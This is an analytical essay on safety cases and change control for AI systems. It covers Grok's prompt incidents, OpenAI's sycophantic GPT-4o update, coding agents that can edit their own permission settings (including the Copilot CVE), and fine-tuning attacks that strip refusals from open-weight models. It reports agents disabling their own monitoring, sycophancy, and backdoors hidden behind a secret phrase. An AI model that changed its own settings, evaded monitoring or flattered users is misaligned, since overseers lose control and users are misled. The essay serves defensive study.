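A sixteen-hour lapse would be fairly short for a safety controller. A plant that needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years on average has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of needing one during those sixteen hours. Grok, however, was answering users throughout, so the harm began with the first bad reply.

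One can also argue that the model was more to blame than the change. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, argued that a small edit to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Giving those models the same three lines would test this. If Bicking is right, Grok's training did not protect it against a faulty prompt. Sound training would have limited the damage from the update to embarrassment, and a safety case for a model trained that way could rely less on control of the prompt.

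### What xAI's remedies could do

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

Publishing a system prompt can't prevent changes to it, but it lets outsiders notice them if the published text matches the prompt in use. In February, users were reading the prompt that Grok was actually using. From May, they could also consult a public copy on GitHub, which xAI had to update by hand. In July, that copy lacked the lines that xAI later blamed. Willison called the manual process inadequate and suggested updating the copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

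An instruction in a system prompt can cause harm even when the public can read it. On 8 July, the day of Grok's worst posts, Fortune (2025) was already reporting criticism of the "politically incorrect" instruction.

xAI did not keep the published prompts current. In late August 2025 it apparently added instructions against misuse, which it published only later, according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regular releases. It and Anthropic were the only two of eight AI companies in the comparison that published their prompts at all. But the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the name under which the company now appears there, showed in September 2026 that nobody had updated the prompts since 18 November 2025. Staff had updated other projects on the same page that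 month. The company was by then offering a newer model, Grok 4.6, as the announcements around xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* show. It is possible that Grok 4.6 runs on prompts from the previous November, but an outdated copy is more likely. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

Of the three remedies, only mandatory review, which implements separation of duties, can prevent a change. The review rule existed in May, but an employee could still change the live prompt by another route, so the review did not meet Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked.

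In its simplest form, change control means that no engineer can edit the live prompt directly. Only a release program can change it, and the program accepts a new version only after a second person has approved it. A few administrators will still be able to alter the release program, so the company also needs a record of their actions that they can't edit. These controls have to cover any code that can add text to the prompt, or they will miss a change like the one in July.

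xAI did not describe the additional checks it promised in May. The U.S. Senate letter, dated 21 July, asked which ones it had put in place. The framework of December 2025 describes role-based access controls on the model's weights, under which an employee's rights depend on the job, as a defence against theft. It describes no procedure for approving changes to the prompt, although it relies on the prompt as a safeguard.

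The round-the-clock team can only detect a bad change and limit the damage. xAI said in May that the team would respond to incidents that automated systems missed, but did not say in July whether the team had started work. By the company's timeline, at least three hours passed between the first sign of trouble, on the morning of 8 July, and staff switching the bot off. A team with permission to switch it off first and investigate afterwards could have shortened that delay. Switching off a bot that replies to posts puts it in a safe state, much as halting a refinery does, and costs far less.

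### An approved change that did harm

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI tested, approved and released a harmful update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

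The update changed the model's weights. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to score a model's replies and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

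The update went through several reviews before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Managers chose to rely on the evaluation and trial results over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, compared with 16 hours for Grok's July failure.

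Access control could not have prevented the changes, because everyone involved had the right to do what they did. The table compares three controls against the changes at both companies.

| Change | Approval by a second person | Comparing the running system with the approved one | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February | Would probably have stopped it | Would have revealed it | Useful only if nobody can release an untested prompt |
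| Grok, May | xAI required a review, but someone got round it | Would have revealed it | Useful only if nobody can release an untested prompt |
| Grok, July | Might have missed it, since the prompt itself looked unchanged | Would have revealed it, if the comparison covered all the text sent to the model | Might have caught it, if testers used threads with hateful posts |
| GPT-4o, April | No help, because OpenAI had approved the update | No help, because the two were identical | Could have caught it with a test for sycophancy |

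The July case shows how testing and access control depend on each other. xAI says that before releasing changes, it tests both the model and the complete bot, including the bot's special prompt. It does not say whether the 7 July update went through those tests. If staff tested the bot without the old instructions and then released it with them, the test results applied to a different system from the one released.

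In response, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release checks and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user ratings look good. It also planned early trials with volunteers for some updates.

OpenAI's prompt edit on the Sunday night shows why review should not be too slow. Prompts are easy to edit, which caused trouble at xAI but let OpenAI reduce the harm before it could replace the model. A rule that every change must wait for a weekly meeting would have prolonged the episode. Having a second on-call engineer approve urgent edits within minutes would preserve the separation of duties.

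A chatbot can also go wrong when nobody at the company has changed anything. Shortly after the July incident, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025). Approval rules could not have caught this because there was no change to approve. A test before release would have come too early, so only monitoring of the live system could have found the problem.

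### When the person in charge orders the change

Requiring a second person to approve prompt changes is useful only if that person can refuse them. In the summer of 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Musk promised to fix this by morning, and that the answer then became low fertility rates, a concern of his. A subordinate asked to approve such a change would be reviewing the wishes of the head of the company. Comparing the running prompt with the approved one wouldn't help either, because the change would have been approved.

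An owner may be entitled to choose a chatbot's politics, and a slanted answer about birth rates does not necessarily make the system unsafe. But the same authority covers the instruction to refuse help with weapons. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, though Musk could presumably have had that deleted too. A safety claim that has to hold against the person in charge therefore needs evidence from people who don't work for that person.

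According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters ran Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. This method isolates the effect of the prompt, but it requires the old prompts and would not have revealed the instructions that xAI's code attached on 7 July.

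The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to include the system prompt in the report they give regulators on each model, as the Future of Life Institute notes. Regulators can compare that copy with later versions, but it doesn't show which prompt is running today. Auditors with continuing access to the live system, along the lines that Brundage and colleagues propose, could check that. Employees may learn of a change before regulators or auditors do. xAI's framework allows them to report breaches of the framework anonymously and promises protection from retaliation, but this would cover a change to the prompt only if the change counted as a breach.

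Outsiders can also question the live bot without the company's help. Suppose a tester asks it 41 randomly chosen questions every day and recognises any altered answer. If a new instruction affects a share *f* of all questions, one day's test has a (1 − *f*)⁴¹ chance of missing it. That chance is practically zero if the instruction affects half of all questions, about 12% if it affects one in 20, and 66% if it affects one in 100. Daily tests of this size would quickly reveal a general change in Grok's politics, but they could take weeks to find an edit that removed the refusal for one type of weapon, unless the testers asked about that weapon every day.

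## Coding agents and their permission settings

Intruders reprogrammed the Saudi controllers, and xAI's own staff or code changed Grok's prompt, whereas a coding agent may be able to change its own settings. Such an agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and calling online services, so a programmer can give it a task such as fixing a bug and leave it to work. It must be able to edit files to do its job, and many of its limits are set by text in files.

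The retailer's programmers might use a coding agent to maintain the website's customer assistant. The agent's safety case might claim that the agent can't read customers' records, send company files to an outside server or release code without a person's agreement. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that an agent running on a workstation without isolation can execute commands and make network requests, which puts passwords, source code and personal files at risk. The retailer's agent could also raise the assistant's filter threshold if the threshold is set in the code it maintains.

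### What limits a coding agent

The most visible limit is the approval prompt, which makes the agent wait for the programmer to approve an action. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets the agent read and search files freely and edit most files in the project, but by default asks before running a command. To reduce prompts, the programmer can create an allowlist of commands that run without approval.

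A sandbox confines programs to certain folders and network addresses. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), explains that the sandbox restricts the agent's commands even after someone has approved them. A programmer who approves a command without understanding it still has some protection.

The agent also reads project files when it starts. These can include written instructions, hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work) and a list of tool servers (programs that give the agent more tools). Like a system prompt, these files shape what the agent does before anyone has typed a request.

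Anthropic describes four kinds of settings file for its coding agent, Claude Code.

| Settings file | Location | Who can normally change it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The programmer's home folder | The programmer | One programmer, in every project |
| Project | The project folder, shared along with the code | Anyone who can change the project's code | Everyone who works on the project |
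| Local | The project folder, but not shared | The programmer | One programmer, in one project |
| Managed | A system folder, or Anthropic's servers | An administrator | Everyone in the organisation |

An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the person who started it, so an agent running under the programmer's account can write to the first three files unless something else prevents it. If the safety claim relies on a setting in one of those files, the agent can change the setting and leave the claim unsupported. Anyone whose text the agent reads and obeys can do the same through the agent.

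### The 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, had this weakness. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, dates the disclosure to 12 August 2025. The setting was in settings.json, in the project's .vscode folder. Copilot could modify project files, including this one, without the user's approval. The people working on the project could also modify it, as intended.

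MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-53773*, lists Microsoft's severity score of 7.8 out of 10, a high rating. The vulnerability allowed an attacker with no rights on the machine to run code there.

Microsoft issued a patch with its advisory. The next month, GitHub (2025) announced a version of VS Code in which the agent asks for confirmation before it edits certain sensitive files. According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent might otherwise change or delete important files, such as configuration files, by accident or through malice. The confirmation narrows the gap that the flaw exposed, whether or not the flaw prompted it. But users choose which files need confirmation through another setting, which also needs protection. Any further setting of the same kind would need protection too, so the protection must eventually rest on something the agent cannot write to.

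Microsoft published two more advisories about Copilot and VS Code that November. In the first, poor checking of the AI's output could let someone with existing rights bypass a security feature (stack.watch, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, 2025). In the second, faulty access control could let such a person run code over a network (stack.watch, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2025).

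An agent may also loosen its limits without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Settings that a project cannot override

Vendors now let an administrator impose settings from outside the project. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* explains that the policy file for CoCo, the data company's coding agent, is in a system folder that only an administrator can write to, so a user's own files and commands can't override it, with a few stated exceptions. GitHub added managed settings for Copilot in VS Code in mid-2026, and administrators can deliver them through device-management software or in a file (GitHub, 2026).

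According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, a managed value in Claude Code overrides any value in the user, project and local files or on the command line, though in a few cases a stricter lower-level value still applies. For example, if a retailer's administrator forbids the agent to read the folder of customer records, a project file that permits it has no effect.

Lists need more care because Claude Code combines the administrator's entries with the programmers'. Programmers can add to the list of permitted actions, so the administrator's list restricts nothing unless the administrator also sets a lock that makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's permission rules. The lock also discards the programmers' own prohibitions, so the administrator has to copy any that matter into the managed file.

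An organisation can also misjudge which of its own policies takes precedence. Claude Code ranks settings from a server first, then device-management policies, then managed files. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the others' contents without a warning. If the retailer's security team puts the ban on reading customer records in a managed file and another team later sets a default model through the server, the ban could stop applying even though nobody changed it. Administrators can configure Claude Code to merge the sources instead. VS Code applies different controls from both of its management systems, and one system takes precedence only where both set the same control, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*.

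A damaged policy can be as dangerous as a missing one. Claude Code refuses to start if a managed policy file is present but invalid. If it can't read a list of prohibited actions, it also withholds the permissions written alongside that list. Engineers call this failing closed, and the Triconex controllers behaved similarly when they stopped the process after a failed check. But Claude Code does start without the file if it is missing, or if the operating system denies access to it and no other policy exists. A minimum software version requirement also lapses if someone mistypes the version number.

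The safety case therefore needs evidence of which settings are in force on each machine. A copy of the file the administrator sent out is not enough, for the same reason that Grok's approved prompt was not enough in July 2025. Claude Code has a status command that shows which policy it is using and which ones it has skipped.

### Protected files and sandboxes

Some settings have to stay in the project folder because a team shares them. Cursor and VS Code both require approval before their agents change configuration files. Cursor also warns that if the programmer has turned on automatic reloading, changes take effect as soon as the agent saves them, possibly before anyone has reviewed them.

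A team needs to check the files that come with a project before an agent reads them. VS Code can open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode that disables agents, and Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* advises staying in that mode until someone has reviewed the project for malicious content. Snowflake's *Security* describes a similar control that keeps hooks, tool servers and instruction files inactive until the user trusts the folder. These files can change after that decision, for example if a colleague adds a hook, so the team should also have a second person review changes to them.

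A sandbox can make some of this protection independent of the agent's behaviour. When the agent runs a command, the operating system starts it with restricted rights and refuses any attempt to write to a forbidden folder, even if the programmer approved the command. But the agent has to be able to write to the project folder, which contains the project's settings. The sandbox protects those settings only if its rules specifically block writes to them.

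Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* recommends sandboxing alongside approval prompts. It also notes that stopping the agent or restoring the project's files does not undo completed commands, network requests or software releases. Unlike the GPT-4o rollback, which gave users the old model again, restoring a settings file would not retrieve customer records that had already left the company.

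### Separate identities for agents

An agent that runs under a programmer's account has no row of its own in the grid of permissions that Anderson described, because the operating system treats the two as one user. File permissions that let the programmer edit a setting therefore let the agent edit it too. If the agent had its own account, the administrator could let it read the settings file but let only the programmer change it. The logs would also show which of them had made a change. Microsoft's *Experimental agentic features* makes it a goal for Windows that people can tell an agent's actions from a user's.

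In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. These standards include OAuth, which issues digital tokens that specify what their holder may do, and SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity that other systems can verify.

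The paper, which asked for public comment, leaves some hard questions open. Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own route to a goal, because nobody may know in advance which rights it will need. The paper also asks whether an agent's permissions can change when it gains access to a new tool partway through a task. It raises further questions about tamper-proof logs and how to connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it. Software development is one of the three uses it suggests. The first phase covers agents inside organisations and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

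Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on these responses to argue that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates them. It criticised the common practice of running an agent under the user's account, which lets the agent impersonate the user and gives it broad access. It also warned that programmers often leave long-lived keys in configuration files, and that anyone who obtains a key can use it.

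In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, Booth (2026) continued the series on agents with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI" on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre has published a summary of the comments and takes further feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet drafted the project description. Organisations that want to give their agents separate identities can build on existing standards, but NIST has not finished a guide to doing so.

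### How the design meets Anderson's demands

Anderson required an enforcement mechanism to be always invoked, protected from tampering and small enough to verify. Managed settings do not fully meet the first requirement. They apply only to Claude Code, so they do not restrict a programmer who uses the same model through another tool. A session that runs on Anthropic's computers does not read the policy file on the programmer's laptop and needs a policy from the server. The sandbox in VS Code applies to the agent's commands, so the assessor has to find out what governs edits and tool calls made without a command. For the programs it covers, a sandbox comes much closer to being always invoked, because every request to open a file has to go through the operating system.

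Protection from tampering depends on who has administrator rights. Many programmers have them on their own machines, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can edit the managed policy. An agent that obtained the same rights could do so too. Device-management software can restore the approved policy on a schedule, and a policy from the server replaces any altered local copy the next time Claude Code fetches it successfully. Both measures shorten the time a change lasts, which works well against a forgotten edit. But an agent can change a setting and act on the change within seconds, so the safety case has to rely on preventing the change. The retailer could remove administrator rights from its programmers, or run the agent on a separate machine where the agent has none.

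The design is weakest on verification. A rule that forbids writing to one folder is short and easy to test, but the operating system that enforces it has tens of millions of lines of code, and Anderson's panel considered a far smaller one too large to verify. The rules for combining settings are also complicated. In Claude Code they vary by setting and by version, so an administrator can hardly work out the result by reading the files and has to test it on a real machine. Cursor offers a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, and that classifier is as hard to verify as the retailer's output filter. Cursor describes its modes for running commands without prompting the user as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

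No current design would fully meet Anderson's requirements. Still, a claim that the agent can't read customer records is much stronger if it relies on an account without access to them than on an approval prompt, because the account's rights are easy to inspect and don't depend on anyone paying attention.

### The habit of approving everything

Approval prompts fail when an agent asks so often that people stop reading them and click "allow" to keep working. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which criminals send so many login requests to someone's phone that the person eventually accepts one.

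A longer allowlist can therefore make an agent safer. If the allowlist lets through a share *s* of harmful requests, and the programmer rejects a share *r* of the rest, the share that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose a programmer who has to approve every action rejects only 30% of harmful requests, so 70% get through. An allowlist then removes most of the prompts for harmless actions but also mistakenly approves 10% of the harmful requests. If the programmer now has time to read the remaining prompts and rejects 80% of the harmful ones, the total that gets through falls to 28%. With these invented rates, the allowlist would have to approve more than 62.5% of harmful requests before more got through than without it. Experiments are needed to measure how much people's attention improves when they see fewer prompts.

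A sandbox also reduces the need for approval requests, since a command that can reach only a copy of the code and no network hardly needs a person's approval. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a set of actions in advance. But an agent that keeps finding unexpected ways to do its task would soon go beyond the agreed actions and have to ask again.

Stricter settings can interfere with legitimate work. An agent without network access can't download a software library it needs. Anthropic's lock on permission rules also affects Cowork, a feature of its desktop app that runs on Claude Code. Cowork loses its standing permission to save files in the user's chosen folders, and its work there fails until an administrator adds a rule restoring that permission. Programmers who meet such obstacles every day may switch to a tool that the policy doesn't cover. NIST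 concludes that the secure option also has to be the easy one for consumers, and the same is probably true for programmers with a deadline.

Some requests should trigger a prompt even if they are rare. A change to the allowlist is among the worst to approve carelessly, because it can raise *s* for every later request. The retailer's administrator can prevent a tired programmer from approving such a change by keeping the list in the managed settings and turning on the lock.

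## Models whose weights anyone can change

An administrator can lock a coding agent's settings because they control the machine, but a developer who publishes a model's weights doesn't control the machines it runs on. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without a filter, write a new system prompt and train it further. The developer therefore can't show that security controls prevent harmful changes or detect them in time, as the fifth step of the argument requires. If the developer can still make a sound safety claim, it doesn't depend on access control.

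Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, because nobody can recall the copies that others have made. By contrast, OpenAI replaced its sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day. Thinking Machines, which released two open-weight models in 2026, acknowledges this permanence in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It still calls safe open-weight models public goods, because they let many people work on AI development and safety and let outsiders inspect training choices.

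If the retailer built its customer assistant on a downloaded open-weight model, it could lock the prompt, the filter and the weights on its own server, and its safety case would rely on those controls as before. But the model developer's safety claim has to cover everyone else's copies too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers consider the whole range of variants other people might make, rather than a single deployed system.

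### How fine-tuning removes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured what fine-tuning does to trained refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, in some runs on harmful requests paired with compliant answers and in others on popular collections of ordinary instructions. They then gave each model 330 new harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score, before and after fine-tuning. (The starting rates vary because the system prompts did.)

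| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The results for ordinary instructions matter even to companies that guard their weights well. A retailer that fine-tuned its assistant on past customer enquiries could weaken its refusals even if everyone involved had permission and meant no harm.

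Newer models are still vulnerable to tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, since a less capable model is less useful to a criminal. They rated replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters (weights) or fewer, but one with 70 billion scored 0.93 in a preliminary test.

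Five of the 21 models had extra training to resist tampering. The most successful defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it cut the model's knowledge-test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Defences did better when the testers limited the attack to 64 training steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. In the best case, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. With published weights, however, the attacker decides how strong the attack is. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and co-authors, which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

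Many people make such changes. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The tags don't show how well the removal worked or what people use the models for. But an attacker may not need to fine-tune a model, because they can download one that someone else has already changed.

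### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

A developer can also keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model and runs it on its own computers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through such a service. The developer can screen the examples, choose the training method and test the new version before the customer can use it, so it still controls access to this configuration change.

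In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful training examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst score when asked to judge them. Qi and colleagues then wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to be obedient. Neither GPT-4 nor any screening tool they tried flagged these, yet training on them raised the share of replies with the worst score from 0% to 87.3%. They told OpenAI before publishing, so its screening may have improved since. Hossain and colleagues describe later attacks that get past screening by mixing a little harmful data into a harmless set or by training the model to have a hidden behaviour.

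A provider can add safety examples to the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of them with the 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful replies after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model also helps, but an attacker can train the model to do well on the test. One of Qi and colleagues' models gave the worst replies to only 4.2% of the ordinary test instructions, but to 63.3% when a secret phrase was added to each instruction.

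None of these controls is reliable alone, but a provider can combine them, filter the fine-tuned model's replies and withdraw the model if a customer misuses it. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning require central control of the process, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Access control can therefore give some support to a claim that a hosted model refuses harmful requests, but none to the same claim about a model whose weights are published.

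### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They object that earlier open-weight releases had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, although determined attackers would use a modified one.

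The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods.

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities survived.
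2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions from public and in-house collections.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system.
4. They compared the results with other models and with OpenAI's danger threshold.

OpenAI calls that threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No single test measures this directly, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too.

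The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 on everything except a set of simulated networks, where no model succeeded without hints. The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity because the original model had never refused the tasks. It failed mostly through general weaknesses such as poor time management, which the training didn't fix.

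According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get. This is a weaker argument for safety than the comparison with the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

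### Why the claim needs no access control

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, express what an open-weight safeguard has to achieve as an inequality. In simplified form, it is

M(*f*, *a*(θ)) ≤ τ for every *a* in A(B) and every *f* in F.

Here θ stands for the published weights and *a* for a modification of them. A(B) is the set of modifications that an attacker with budget B can make, and F is a set of ways to question the model. M is the harmful ability that a test then measures, and τ is its highest acceptable level. For gpt-oss, B was millions of dollars and τ was the High threshold.

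A claim that the published model refuses harmful requests covers only the case where nobody modifies its weights, whereas the gpt-oss claim covers every modification within the budget. Preventing those modifications would add nothing to the gpt-oss claim, because it already assumes that people will make them.

An inability claim, which says that a model can't do a certain harmful thing, can therefore hold even when anyone can modify the model, as long as the ability would still be missing after the strongest modification that anyone will make. The second step of the argument therefore doesn't apply to inability claims. But a developer who publishes weights has to give up claims that rest on trained refusals or filters, because anyone who has the weights can remove them.

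Testers can't try every modification in A(B), so they try a few and infer that the rest would do no better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, lacking, for example, any previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also simple, and other researchers have got better results by letting several AI agents divide up a task. However, three further ways of raising the cybersecurity scores each gained no more than four percentage points. Letting the model try repeatedly could help more. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a program's code in private, but could give away an intruder on a live network.

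An attacker could also restore knowledge that the developer left out. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources when it trained gpt-oss. To estimate the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found similar biology scores. The reduction therefore probably did little to make the model safer, and an attacker might gain little by reversing it.

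The safety claim can stop being true as attack methods improve, even though the published weights stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs $5 million today and better methods cut the price by two thirds every year. After three years it would cost about $185,000, which many more people can afford. New tools can also invalidate the claim by supplying a skill the model lacks. The developer of a closed model could respond by adding a filter, but the publisher of an open model can only warn people. The publisher therefore needs a wide margin at release between the model's measured ability and the threshold.

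More capable models may leave no margin. In 2025, open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, and OpenAI had begun to treat one closed model as having High capability in biology as a precaution. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. Developers could not then truthfully claim that such a model lacked the dangerous ability unless they found a way to remove that ability and prevent others from restoring it.

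### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means making a trained model lose a particular piece of knowledge or skill. Proud and Fram, who work for the AI company Reflection, tested several unlearning methods on harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as geography and the programming language Perl. None of them both resisted attack and left neighbouring skills intact.

In one experiment, editing a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter model removed more than half of its ability to write working Perl. In all five runs, its Python and general language skills stayed within preset limits. But fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance every time. Edits to more layers usually damaged other skills or reduced the model's output to fragments.

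The question format also affected the result. In eight runs on geographical facts, unlearning reduced the models' accuracy to between 47% and 60% when they ranked possible completions of a sentence. When the testers instead compared how strongly each model answered "yes" to each candidate, the correct candidate ranked first for every fact. A developer who had tested only the first format might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training can't support an open-weight safety case on its own.

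### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A model may be harder to corrupt if it never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with certain biology documents removed. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main collection. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the suspect documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

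The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology related to biological weapons, but no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned them on the kind of text the filter had removed, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

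The protection failed when the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, which they could use as well as an unfiltered model could. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model may add little if an attacker can look the information up.

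Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows but not what it is willing to do. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text without toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than other models. They suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or obedient without precise knowledge. Filtering would be of little use for the retailer's assistant, which needs to know which cleaning products form a poisonous gas when mixed so that it can warn customers.

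### What later tests found

The Deep Ignorance models resisted 10,000 steps, but running that many is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would take about ten hours on a single powerful chip and cost about $50. This assumes the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the text to be the main obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its companion sets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

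Maiwald and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was at most about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

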